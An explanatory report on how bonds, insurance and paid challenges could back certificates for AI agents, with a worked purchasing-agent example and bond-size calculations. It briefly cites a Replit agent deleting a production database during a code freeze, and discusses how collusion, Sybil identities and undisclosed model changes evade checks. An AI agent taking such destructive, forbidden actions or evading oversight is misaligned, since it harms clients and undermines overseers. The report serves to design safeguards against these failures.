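# Certifying AI agents with bonds, insurance and paid challenges, and how these schemes fail

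## What a certificate promises, and the worked example

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that plans how to reach a goal and uses tools to edit files, send messages, place orders and so on. A certificate for an AI agent is a statement by a third party, the certifier, that a named agent in a named configuration meets a stated requirement. The developer is the firm that builds or runs the agent and wants the certificate. Similarly, accountants sign company accounts, laboratories test electrical goods, and rating agencies grade corporate debt. In all these cases, a false certificate looks just like a true one and costs less to produce, because nobody had to do the testing.

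Designers of certification schemes can make a false certificate expensive for the people behind it in several ways. They can require a bond, which is money that someone locks up in advance and loses if a specified failure is discovered. They can bring in an insurer, who charges more when the risk is higher. Or they can pay outsiders to prove certificates wrong.

### Why buyers want a third party

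A firm that lets an agent handle its purchasing takes on a risk it can barely inspect. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. They found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. The index covers only public information, so some of these developers may well test in private, but buyers have to decide without seeing those tests. Even an announced test can be uninformative. HubSpot, which sells a tool for building business agents, reports that a security firm carried out a penetration test (a commissioned attack on its own system) but publishes neither the method nor the results.

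The formats in which agents advertise their skills don't show how reliable those skills are. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, and Agent2Agent, a standard by which agents call one another, describe how to call a skill but have no field for how often it works, what evidence supports the claim or when the claim expires. In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) concludes that a reliable agent and a bad one can publish the same listing, and applies an argument that the economist George Akerlof made in 1970. Buyers who cannot tell good from bad pay an average price. That price is too low for good sellers, so they leave or stop trying, and average quality falls. Mittal argues by analogy and measures no actual market.

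*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants, acting as buyers, could do a task themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. With no information about quality, they delegated too little when few systems were bad and too much when bad systems were common. Showing them only each system's accuracy improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. But even participants with full information delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. The accuracy scores were incomplete but true, because the experimenters supplied them, whereas a client reading a real certificate has no guarantee that its claims are true.

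The problem grows when agents operate outside the organisation that deploys them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents under one organisation's control, agents that share agreed rules with others, and agents that work on the open internet, where no central authority exists. From the first setting to the third, the firm that deploys an agent can apply fewer of the useful controls itself. For example, a client can set rules for its own purchasing agent but not for the agents that sell to it.

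### Why a certificate alone may be worth little

Third-party assurance looks like the obvious remedy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that shared independent assessments save each client from paying for its own evaluation and let careful developers compete on something other than marketing. They write about the companies that train the most capable models, but the same reasoning applies to firms that build agents on those models.

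A client who could not judge the agent must now judge the certifier. Mittal answers this objection by proposing that certifiers publish tests anyone can re-run, and that clients compare a certifier's predictions with their own later experience. He concedes that the trust problem returns where a test is expensive to repeat. Comparing predictions with later events also takes a long time when the events are rare, as the example below shows.

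The developer usually chooses and pays the certifier, which wants to keep the developer as a customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that when firms chose and paid their own auditors, 29% of environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat falsely reported pollution readings as within the legal limit.

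Certificates can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, the software around it or the way people use it can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. An agent's developer often controls only some of these changes, since nearly all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The phrase "in a named configuration" is therefore an important part of the definition of a certificate.

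### A purchasing agent with spending safeguards

In the worked example, a developer sells a purchasing agent that orders supplies for a client. A certifier has certified that the agent has working spending safeguards, such as limits on order size and checks on new suppliers. The figures are invented and stay fixed throughout. The safeguards cost the developer $20,000 a year. A breach, in which the agent spends money it should not have, costs the client $500,000. The yearly chance of a breach is 1% with safeguards and 10% without them. To keep the example simple, there is at most one breach a year, and the client cares only about average losses.

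| | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of safeguards | $20,000 | $0 |
| Yearly chance of a breach | 1% | 10% |
| Expected breach loss per year | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Total expected cost per year | $25,000 | $50,000 |

The safeguards cost $20,000 a year and avoid $45,000 of expected loss, so the two firms together come out $25,000 ahead. But the developer pays the $20,000, while the client gets the $45,000 benefit. A developer that quietly switches the safeguards off saves $20,000 a year, and it has no financial reason to keep them on unless it faces a lawsuit, a lost contract or some other penalty.

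Akerlof's argument explains why the market does not correct this on its own. A fully informed client would pay up to $45,000 a year more for the agent with safeguards. A client that cannot tell the agents apart, and believes that half the developers have safeguards, would pay $22,500 extra for any agent. That is more than the $20,000 the safeguards cost, but a developer collects it with or without them, so it earns more by dropping them. As more developers do so, the extra payment shrinks. Once fewer than about 44% of developers have safeguards, it no longer covers the $20,000, and even a developer that would like to be honest would lose money on safeguards.

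The client learns very little from a year without a breach, because even an agent without safeguards gets through nine years in ten with none. A client that starts out giving the safeguards a 50% chance of working should raise that to 52% after one clean year and 62% after five. A breach is far more informative, since it would lower the same client's estimate from 50% to 9%, but it doesn't prove that the safeguards don't work. If half the developers are careful, about one breach in eleven will happen to a careful one. The certifier claimed that the safeguards work, not that no breach would ever occur, so a scheme that treats every breach as proof of a false certificate will punish some honest developers.

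### Bonds, insurance and paid challenges

A bond gives the people behind a certificate something to lose if they are wrong. The developer, the certifier or both lock up money in advance and forfeit it under an agreed rule if someone proves a stated failure. Many sources call the money a stake, and call taking all or part of it slashing. Because the money is already locked up, the injured party doesn't have to chase a firm that has spent it or closed. Mittal suggests bonds for certifiers in particular, with the harmed client receiving the bond if a repeat of the test shows an inflated result. The danger is wrongful slashing, which means taking a bond from a party that did nothing wrong. In the example, a rule that took the developer's bond after any breach would affect a careful developer about once in a hundred years of operation, and a careless one once in ten.

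Insurance can cover a loss larger than the responsible firm can pay, and it can put a price on the difference between careful and careless firms. Because the insurer pays covered losses in return for a premium, it has its own reason to find out whether the safeguards work. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, lists the tools that insurers use: safety standards as a condition of cover, lower premiums for safer practice, audits, and refusal to pay when the policyholder broke the terms. Insurance also brings adverse selection, where the riskiest parties are the keenest to buy cover if the price does not reflect their risk, and moral hazard, where a party takes less care because someone else bears the loss. People disagree about whether the benefits outweigh these problems. Trout, a research fellow at the insurer AIUC (which has its own standard for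 agents, AIUC-1), thinks that insurers can reduce harm where firms already had too little reason for care. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom he sets out to answer, doubt that liability insurers will price AI risks in a way that encourages safety.

Paid challenges give people a reason to check claims that would otherwise go unchecked. A challenger disputes a certificate or claim, usually by posting their own bond, and earns a reward if they are right. Many schemes pair this with an optimistic mechanism, which accepts a claim unless someone disputes it within a set period called the challenge window. This keeps costs down because undisputed claims need no judge. The weakness is known as the verifier's dilemma. When cheating is rare, challengers earn too little to keep checking, and once nobody checks, cheating becomes profitable. A claim may therefore go undisputed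 because it is true or because nobody thought it worth checking.

### How the parts depend on one another

A bond depends on proof of failure, someone who looks for that proof, and an adjudicator who decides disputes. If any of these is missing, the rest of the scheme loses most of its force. For example, a large bond deters nobody if no one can show that the safeguards were off. The adjudicator may be a court, a jury, a vote among token holders, a program or an AI model.

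*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) puts the whole chain into one design, called Recourse. For example, an agent might delete too many rows from a customer's database. Before the agent may act, its operator registers a contract that fixes which data the agent may touch, how to restore them, which remaining losses qualify for compensation and how to compute the payout. The operator also locks a bond that covers the largest possible payout. When the agent acts, the system stores a signed receipt that describes the data before and after. Once someone notices the failure, a restore program runs and produces a second receipt showing what it could not repair. The claimant then asserts the remaining loss and posts a bond on that assertion. If nobody disputes it within the challenge window, the claimant receives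 the payout from the operator's bond. If the evidence is weaker, for instance because only the operator's software signed the receipt and not the database provider, the claim goes to an outside arbitrator.

The design also has gaps. Recourse does not pay anyone to watch for breaches, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that small or obscure claims will stay exposed until there is a market for paid watchers. They exclude harms that no one can bound or repair, such as leaked data and irreversible money transfers. A purchasing agent that pays a fraudulent supplier may have made an irreversible transfer, so the scheme might not cover the $500,000 breach in the example.

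Insurance can take over several of these roles. *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026) proposes a design in which the insurer posts the bond on the agent's behalf, charges a premium and gets access to the agent's private logs. A client who suffers a loss files a claim with a small bond. If the insurer refuses to pay, the client can escalate by posting a further bond, which the insurer must match, and a verifier then decides. The losing side forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee. Hu and Chen prove that, under conditions on the size of the payments, there is an equilibrium in which the agent behaves honestly and the insurer pays valid claims without a dispute. The proof assumes a verifier that never errs. This is a strong assumption, because the threat of an accurate verdict keeps everyone honest at the earlier steps.

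All of this assumes that the parties check one another. In collusion, they instead act together for a shared gain, as when a certifier and a developer agree to split the savings from switching off safeguards. A single party can get the same effect with Sybil identities, which it controls but presents as independent, so ten approving reviewers may be one person.

### Smart contracts, tokens and on-chain records

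Much of the recent work on agents assumes a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in sync so that no single computer can rewrite it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and release it according to fixed rules. A token is a unit that the ledger tracks. Some tokens stand for dollars and can serve as a bond, while others carry voting rights that can be used to settle disputes. An on-chain record is an entry that anyone can read and nobody can quietly delete. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft standard for on-chain registries of agents, leaves slashing to other systems.

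A smart contract can guarantee that the bond is there and that its owner cannot withdraw it early, but somebody outside has to report whether the agent's safeguards were running. In a simulated database workload, Bindschaedler and colleagues found that their bonds cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and local repair alone. An ordinary escrow account run by one trusted company did exactly as well. The blockchain adds protection when the parties do not trust any one company to hold the money, accept disputes and pay out.

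Bonds and insurance are much older than AI agents, and they can be combined with certificates without any modern technology. Courts have long taken bail, and builders post performance bonds that pay the customer if they abandon the job. Trout notes that fire insurers in Philadelphia in the 1700s encouraged building in brick, and that property insurers later paid for the standards and certification of electrical equipment.

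### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence on whether these schemes work comes from outside AI: environmental audits, credit ratings, cyber insurance (cover against hacking and data loss) and prediction markets, where people bet on future events and someone must rule on what happened. Work on agents themselves dates largely from 2025 and 2026 and consists mostly of designs, simulations and early deployments. Mittal's paper is conceptual, Hu and Chen offer a short proof, and Recourse runs on a test network without real money. The British research funder ARIA was still consulting on its programme for tools that let agents make secure agreements when it published *Scaling Trust* (2026). Commercial cover is further along, and Trout names four start-ups competing to price or sell it.

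The older fields give better data, but about things that differ from AI agents. In Gujarat, the researchers could check an auditor by sending a second team to measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks, but an agent may be running on a different model by then.

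## Defining a claim that can be proved false

The parties must agree on what would make a certificate false before anyone can lose a bond over it. In the worked example, the certifier states that the purchasing agent has working spending safeguards. Suppose the agent pays $500,000 to a fraudster. The client says the safeguards didn't work, and the developer replies that they ran as designed and the fraud got past them. Both readings fit the wording. A usable claim must specify what the certifier promises, which agent the promise covers, and what evidence would show a breach.

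### Claims that a program can check

A program can check the claim "the agent never paid a supplier that was not on the client's approved list." Anyone who compares the list with the bank's payment records will get the same answer. "The agent gave good purchasing advice" needs judgment, because competent buyers disagree about advice, and a contract that looked cheap in March may look expensive in June. Someone has to decide such a dispute, which costs money and makes the result harder to predict. For many claims, it depends on how much detail the certificate gives. For example, "the agent checks new suppliers" is vague unless the certificate lists the checks.

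A narrow claim doesn't cover every way an agent can fail. An agent that buys only from listed suppliers, as claimed, can still pay twice the market price or order far more than its owner needs. Adding checks helps only up to a point. *EnvOS* (2026) certifies the simulated environments in which researchers test computer-using agents. It runs 389 automatic checks on three environments and still presents the result as a "bounded certifier", which proves nothing beyond the properties tested.

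The claim also determines who holds the evidence. If the developer promised that no breach would occur, the client's bank statement could settle a dispute, but even careful developers would sometimes break the promise. If the developer promised that the order limit and the supplier check ran before every payment, a careful developer would rarely break the promise, but the proof would be in the developer's own logs. The claim about the approved list avoids both problems. If a working safeguard blocks every payment to an unlisted supplier, such a payment shows that the safeguard was off or faulty, and the bank has a record of it. The parties would need a dated copy of the list, because otherwise the client could remove a supplier from it after the payment and claim the bond.

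### When the agent changes

A certificate covers a named configuration, so a new model, prompt or tool may put the agent outside it. Ending the certificate after every change would make developers pay for new tests constantly, but if it survived every change, it would soon describe an agent that no longer exists. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for agents in drug development, recommends retesting in proportion to risk, because there are too many possible combinations of inputs, tools and conditions to test them all.

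*R-BED* (2026) sets out a register that records, for each piece of evidence behind a claim, the exact model, prompts, tools, permissions and monitoring in place during the test, and a deadline for reviewing the evidence. It also records how much the claim depends on each part of that setup. The effect of a change follows from that dependence and the size of the change.

| How much the claim depends on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
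|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Evidence invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

The size of a change can be misleading, though. Deleting one sentence from a prompt could remove the purchasing agent's supplier check, and a developer would probably log the edit as a patch. *R-BED* would then require a person to review it if somebody had declared the prompt critical. Aviation has a stricter rule for the software tools that engineers use to certify aircraft. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a changed tool needs requalification if the change affects the relationship between the tool's outputs and the certification objectives, however small the change looks. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also judges a change by its effects, whether the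 change began inside the agent or in its surroundings. For example, a client that connects the agent to a second bank account has not changed the agent, but has changed what a failure could cost.

Expiry is easier to enforce when the certificate lists the events that end it. The list in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) includes use in a new setting, the power to take more consequential actions, the removal of a critical control, and any change to the model or surrounding software that can alter the tested behaviour. If many agents run on one platform, a material change to the platform voids all their profiles at once. The certifier could then have to retest hundreds of agents in the same week.

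Quick screening tests can reduce that burden. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) certifies how reliably an agent picks suitable tools from a fixed pool. When the pool changes, the developer first runs a sample of requests through the search step and compares the tools it returns with those it returned before. A full retest follows only if the difference exceeds a threshold. Adding harmless tools lowered the certified figure only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.17 in one test and from 0.22 to 0.19 in another.

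These rules all fail if the developer hides a change, or doesn't know of one because the model's supplier made it. *CertClaim* (2026) tests whether a coding-agent service runs the model it claims to run. Three earlier methods wrongly accused 14.6%, 14.6% and 20.0% of honest services even in an ordinary deployment. *CertClaim* caught 97% of false claims on average at a setting that wrongly accuses 1% of honest services. That result is enough to start an investigation but not, on its own, to take a firm's bond, because if 5% of services cheated, about one in six accusations would be wrong. Every method also failed to detect a light blend of a model with its predecessor, because the blend changed the agent's behaviour less than authorised changes did.

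The bond should stay locked for a time after a certificate lapses, to cover what the agent did while the certificate was in force. Otherwise, a developer who noticed a breach before the client did could change the model, let the certificate lapse and withdraw the money.

### Sorting harms before the agent acts

Recourse, a design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, illustrates a fully specified claim. An operator must register a contract and lock a bond before its agent may act. The motivating case is an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything.

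Actions fall into three groups, depending on what can go wrong. Reversible actions, such as writing a new version of a file when the old one still exists, need only a reliable undo. Compensable actions, such as an over-broad deletion when a snapshot exists or a cloud setting that runs up a limited bill, can cause a loss that the parties can measure and cap in advance. Leaked data, irreversible transfers and physical effects are excluded harms, and an agent needs a person's approval before it does anything that risks them. A payout cap in the contract doesn't make an excluded harm compensable, because it limits only the payment, not the harm.

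Before a compensable action, the operator's software checks that the action is eligible. The action must not be able to affect anything outside the agreed resources. A working recovery method must exist, with a recent enough snapshot and permission to use it. The contract must name the evidence, cover only measurable losses, and set a payout for every possible result of the recovery. The bond must cover all open claims plus the largest payout that the new action could cause.

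After a failure, the claim must pass a second test to settle without a judge. The receipts must show what the agent did, that it stayed within scope, and that the recovery ran. They must also account for every kind of loss the contract covers and contain every number the payout formula needs. If a claim is within scope but fails any other part of the test, it goes to an arbitrator.

The strength of the evidence depends on who vouches for it, and Bindschaedler and colleagues distinguish four levels. The last column shows how each level applies to the purchasing agent's records.

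| Level | Who vouches for the record | Route | Purchasing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Anyone, by replaying the action from public data | Stands unless challenged | Payment on a public blockchain |
| L1 | The provider of the system that the agent acted on | Stands unless challenged | Record signed by the bank |
| L2 | The operator's own software | Arbitration | Developer's log |
| L3 | The claimant, by telling what happened | Default rule in the contract | Client's email |

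### The deleted database, step by step

Their main example is the over-broad deletion, for which they fix the amounts and the contents of each receipt.

1. The operator registers a contract for deletions in one named part of the database. The payout depends on rows lost and downtime, with a cap of $1,000 per claim, and the bond is $10,000.
2. The agent deletes too much. Software between the agent and the database issues a receipt with the time, the affected resource and digital fingerprints of the data before and after.
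3. Once someone notices, a restore program runs from the snapshot. Its receipt records whether the restore succeeded and what is still missing.
4. The claimant submits both receipts with a bonded claim for the rest, and the operator's bond pays out by the formula unless someone disputes the claim in time.

The restore comes before the payout so that the claimant can show the measured damage that remains. If the scheme took the bond first, it would have to rely on an estimate of the damage, which no receipt could confirm. The agent can keep working in the meantime, as long as the bond still covers everything outstanding.

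The routing rules leave a gap. If the agent deletes rows outside the agreed part of the database, the claim fails the scope test and the scheme excludes it. The operator runs the eligibility test that should have blocked the deletion, so the customer has the least protection when the operator's controls have failed most badly.

### What the evaluation found

Bindschaedler and colleagues ran most of their tests on a simulated workload in which they injected chosen faults and the same random seed always produced the same run. In one comparison on the same sequence of database calls, uncompensated harm, counted as one unit per deleted row, was 6,796 units with no protection, 5,000 with local repair and 2,470 with Recourse. Across ten seeds, Recourse reduced uncompensated harm by an average of 49.8% relative to local repair, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 12.6 percentage points.

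Bond payouts account for 1,198 units of the gain in the single comparison, slightly less than half. The other 1,332 came from the admission rules, which kept some calls from running. The centralized escrow necessarily matched these figures because it used the same payout rule, cap and faults. The results therefore support writing down the scope, recovery and payout in advance, whoever holds the money.

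In the tests with bad actors, when claimants inflated their losses and nobody challenged them, the loss rose about fivefold, from 3,782 units to 18,853. When both sides post equal bonds, a rational challenger acts only if it is at least 50% sure that the claim is false. When challengers colluded, and the simulation let them capture half of the disputes, the false-rejection rate was 0.58. In the usual sense of the term, this would mean that 58% of valid claims were rejected. But the rate was 1.00 in the run with a dishonest claimant, where the scheme was right to reject the inflated claims, so the measure may also include other refusals.

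A bond of ten times the payout cap covered up to eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen. Bindschaedler and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten claims. One bad update to an AI agent's model can exceed this limit by causing the same failure for every client on the same day.

A deterministic harness can show that software follows its specification. Recourse sent all nine types of injected fault, and the fault-free case, to the intended route. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this a conformance test because they wrote the router, the rules and the expected answers themselves. A harness also allows fair comparisons, because every system faces the same faults, and it can reveal which assumption matters most, here the presence of a challenger. It can't show how often real agents delete the wrong rows, whether anyone would bother to watch, or what a determined attacker would try.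 The confidence interval reflects only variation between simulated runs, so a company with a different database and different mistakes could see a result well outside it.

The more realistic tests were smaller. In 60 trials on local copies of a database, a code repository and a cloud settings store, the software rejected 19 actions as out of scope and produced receipts for the rest. All the receipts were L2 because the operator controlled everything, so any claim on them would have gone to arbitration. On the public test network, the team had to use a mock arbitrator because the arbitration service Kleros doesn't run there, so no real arbitrator has decided a claim under the scheme. The cost of processing an undisputed claim is also uncertain. It is $278, or 28% of the $1,000 cap, at one assumed level of blockchain fees, and less than a cent at the test network's own fee level.

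### Which agent the certificate belongs to

In Recourse, each promise covers one action on one resource by one operator. A certificate for an agent must cover the agent itself, so it needs a stable way to identify that agent. ERC-8004, a draft standard by De Rossi and colleagues, sets up three on-chain registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it. The Reputation Registry collects ratings from clients. The Validation Registry records the results of independent checks as scores from 0 to 100, so it is the natural place for a certificate.

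The owner of an agent's number can edit the file behind it and can also sell the number. A certificate that named only the number would pass to the buyer, even if the buyer ran a different agent. The underlying model isn't part of the identity either. In the forum thread where De Rossi and colleagues presented the standard, a developer called this a big gap, since the same agent can behave very differently on another model. Someone replied that validators should check the model where it matters, and that reputation is enough elsewhere.

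Reputation in these registries is currently worth very little. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and reputation record on three blockchains from the standard's launch in January 2026 to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
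| Share of reviewers showing coordinated Sybil behaviour | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no valid feedback left after removal of flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

"Live" here means that the registration file declares a service, so the share of agents that actually work may be even lower. To find Sybil reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to the account that first sent it money and flagged groups with a common source. This method could wrongly flag unrelated users, for instance when one platform pays their first fees, but the wallets' behaviour supports the general picture. One operator on Base funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those wallets never did anything again. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked wallets out of only 76 reviewers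 wrote about three quarters of all feedback.

Ratings are also easy to manipulate. The registry bars an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can do so from another wallet. It sets almost no limits on the size of a rating, so a single rating of about minus 155,000 would bring the most-reviewed agent's average, 99.9 across 1,552 ratings, down to zero. De Rossi and colleagues expect clients to count only ratings from reviewers they trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that the systems for judging reviewers don't exist yet. No one had deployed the Validation Registry on the three main networks either, so there were no on-chain certificates to study.

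### Why cheap identities weaken penalties

A penalty tied to an identity can't cost the owner more than replacing that identity would. Suppose a registry removes the purchasing agent's developer after a breach. The developer can register again for a transaction fee and keep saving $20,000 a year by leaving the safeguards off. The new registration also frees the developer from bad ratings and bans, and from any debt beyond the bond unless the client can find the company behind the old name.

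A bond protects clients better than distrusting every newcomer does, because taking a new name does not recover a forfeited bond, while general distrust penalizes honest newcomers for what others did under earlier names. The bond protects clients only up to its amount. For larger losses, the certificate has to name something expensive to replace, such as a registered company that a court can reach, in addition to the agent's number and configuration. Likewise, a certifier that can reappear under a new name after a scandal has little reason to protect the reputation of its old one.

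### Signs of a badly defined claim

A designer can test a claim before anyone relies on it by asking two people who didn't write it to apply its text to invented cases. Bindschaedler and colleagues had two annotators label ten cases from the text of their contract. The annotators agreed on eight and differed over a restore that only partly worked and a loss above the cap, both of which a claimant and an operator would be likely to dispute. If people disagree this often about a contract written for machines to check, they will probably disagree more about a looser phrase such as "working spending safeguards".

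A single overall score is another sign that a claim may be hard to prove false. ERC-8126, a draft Ethereum standard for verifying agents, averages up to five checks into one risk score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst. The checks cover things such as the agent's wallet, its website and the authenticity of its picture, but not its behavior. An agent that scored 100 on the wallet check and 0 on the other four would average 20, which counts as low risk. Only the holder of the agent's wallet receives the detailed results, so an outsider who doubted the score would have no specific result to challenge.

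Once a scheme is running, its disputes can show that a claim is badly defined. The claim needs rewriting if the parties mostly argue about what its words mean, as happens with ambiguous questions on the prediction market Polymarket. It also needs rewriting if disputes that were supposed to be settled mechanically keep going to an arbitrator, or if losses that everyone blames on the agent keep falling under an exclusion. The risk of such exclusions is a reason to read scope rules, such as those of AIUC-1, before the headline claim. A certificate that has been through several model upgrades with no recorded review probably no longer describes the agent. A lack of disputes means little if only the developer can see the logs.

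## Choosing the size of the bond

A bond deters a developer from cheating if cheating costs more, on average, than it saves. In the worked example, switching off the safeguards saves $20,000 a year. A careful developer can lose a bond too, so what matters is how much more often a careless one loses it. The smallest bond that works is:

bond = yearly saving ÷ (yearly chance that a careless developer loses the bond − yearly chance that a careful one does)

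The answer depends heavily on which event costs the developer its bond.

### Losing the bond after a breach

Suppose the developer loses its whole bond whenever someone proves that a breach occurred, and that clients can prove half of all breaches. A careless developer has a 10% chance of a breach each year, so it has a 5% chance of losing the bond. A careful one has a 1% chance of a breach and a 0.5% chance of losing the bond. Carelessness therefore raises the yearly chance of losing the bond by 4.5 percentage points, which is the chance of proof (0.5) times the rise in breach risk (0.09). If being careful costs $20,000 a year, the bond must be more than $20,000 / 0.045, or about $444,444, for the expected loss to outweigh the saving from carelessness.

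A bond this large is expensive even for a developer that never loses it. If the developer could earn 10% a year on the money elsewhere, or has to borrow it at 10%, locking up $444,444 costs $44,444 a year. A careful developer also loses the bond about once in 200 years, which costs $2,222 a year on average. The bond therefore costs more than twice as much as the safeguards.

With the safeguards included, the developer would have to charge an extra $66,667 a year. The client would pay at most an extra $47,222, which is the $45,000 of breach losses that the safeguards prevent plus $2,222 in expected payments if it receives the forfeited bond. The two firms wouldn't agree to this, even though the safeguards are worth having.

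The scheme could be worthwhile if clients could prove more breaches or if capital cost less. If they could prove every breach, the bond would fall to $222,222 and its capital cost to $22,222 a year, slightly less than the $25,000 a year that the firms gain from the safeguards. The bond could also earn interest while it is locked up. If clients can prove only half of breaches, the scheme breaks even when the capital cost after interest is about 5.6% a year instead of 10%.

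### Losing the bond when an inspection exposes the certificate

Now suppose someone can find out the safeguards are off without waiting for a breach, for example by inspecting the agent's configuration or asking the agent to pay an unlisted supplier. If such checks have a 50% chance each year of exposing a false certificate and never flag a careful developer, a $40,000 bond is enough.

| | Bond lost after a proved breach | Bond lost when an inspection exposes a false certificate |
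|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of loss, careless developer | 5% | 50% |
| Yearly chance of loss, careful developer | 0.5% | 0% |
| Smallest bond that deters | $444,444 | $40,000 |
| Yearly capital cost at 10% | $44,444 | $4,000 |
| Expected yearly slashing of a careful developer | $2,222 | $0 |

Better detection allows a smaller bond. The scheme leaves the two firms better off as long as inspections cost less than $21,000 a year. If one inspection cost $8,000 and was always accurate, the cheapest plan would be to inspect in half of all years. That would cost an average of $4,000 a year for inspections, plus $4,000 for holding the bond. Inspecting every year would halve the bond but raise the total to $10,000, and inspecting one year in four would double the bond and also cost $10,000.

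Inspectors' mistakes make the bond larger. If inspectors wrongly accuse 5% of careful developers each year, the gap shrinks from 50 to 45 points and the bond rises to $44,444. A careful developer then loses an average of $2,222 a year to slashing, the same as under the breach rule, but ties up only a tenth of the capital.

The calculation so far covers only a developer who switches off every safeguard. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) generalises the formula. It divides the temptation to cheat by the detection gap for each way of cheating, and the largest result sets the size of the penalty. Small cuts to the safeguards can require the largest bonds. Suppose the developer stops updating its list of known fraudsters, which saves $4,000 a year and raises the breach risk from 1% to 2%. Under the breach rule, deterring this takes an $800,000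 bond, nearly twice the bond needed to deter switching off the safeguards entirely.

The same framework counts lost reputation as part of the penalty, alongside the slashed bond. A developer that would lose $30,000 of future business if an inspection exposed it needs only another $10,000 in bond. A newcomer, or a developer that can return under another name, has no such business to lose and needs a bond for the full $40,000.

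### Bonds in older economics

Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed a version of this in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) to stop police officers and inspectors from taking bribes. An officer would pay an entrance fee equal to the temptation to misbehave, receive the interest on it as extra salary, and get the fee back as a pension unless caught. Because of the interest, the fee costs an honest officer nothing unless they have to borrow it at a higher rate. The same applies to developers, which is a reason to hold bonds in something that pays interest.

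Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that a party whose assets are smaller than the harm it may cause takes too little care, because it can never lose more than it has. For example, even if a court could take everything, a developer with $100,000 in total would lose on average only $4,500 a year under the breach rule by dropping the safeguards, far less than the $20,000 it would save. Shavell later pointed out (2005) that requiring minimum assets also shuts out some parties whose activity would do more good than harm.

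A bond doesn't increase what a poor developer can pay, so it only partly solves Shavell's judgment-proof problem, in which firms that can't pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to prevent it. But if inspections expose false certificates, a $100,000 bond is enough to deter them even if the chance of exposure is only 20% a year. Better detection allows smaller bonds, so smaller firms can take part.

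### What proposals for agents assume

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, design a market in which agents bid for tasks and lock up a stake for each one. Three agents carry out the same task so that the results can be compared. For a high-risk task in a mission worth $100,000, they calculate a stake of $376,259:

stake = value at risk ÷ (chance of detection × share of the stake taken) = $100,000 ÷ (0.805 × 0.33)

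The formula gives a minimum bond of $376,259. The paper recommends three times that amount in practice, about $1.13 million, to allow for errors in the estimated chance of detection. One passage wrongly describes the $376,259 as already including this margin.

The 0.805 chance of detection rests on several guesses. Each honest agent is given a 50% chance of noticing a cheat, so three honest agents together notice 87.5% of the time. If one of the three colludes, that falls to 75%, and if two or more collude, to zero. Ruan and Zhang assume each agent has a 12% chance of being willing to collude, a figure that comes from a formula with assumed inputs. They also assume the agents' mistakes are independent. If all the agents notice or miss the same things, as copies of one model might, the chance of detection drops to 0.48 and the stake rises to $631,145.

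Because only a third of the stake is taken, a cheat loses about $124,000. Taking all of a $124,000 stake would deter cheating just as well. The remaining $252,000 of the larger stake is locked up but isn't at risk for that failure, though it could cover later ones.

The formula also leaves out honest mistakes, and it assumes that a cheat can steal the whole value of the mission. A bond large enough to deter neglect may be far too small to deter theft. In the worked example, the developer gains $20,000 by skimping on safeguards. If it instead wanted to steal the $500,000 and had a 50% chance of getting away with it, the bond would have to exceed $1 million.

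*ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for supply chains, applies similar reasoning to suppliers who post stakes of about 1.5 times the value of a transaction. With a 50% chance of detection, the stake must equal the gain from cheating if a supplier who is caught has to give that gain back, and twice the gain if the supplier keeps it. The $40,000 bond in the worked example is twice the $20,000 saving because the developer keeps what it saved. If the scheme could recover the year's saving, a $20,000 bond would be enough.

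A large stake is much cheaper to lock up for a short task than for a long one. Ruan and Zhang estimate that locking up $376,259 for one day costs $103 at 10% a year. Holding the same sum behind a certificate for a year would cost about $37,600. Using five agents per task instead of three raises the chance of detection to 0.934 and cuts the stake to $324,293. This saves about $14 a day in capital costs but multiplies the cost of doing the work by 1.67. With model costs of a dollar or less per task, the extra agents are worth it.

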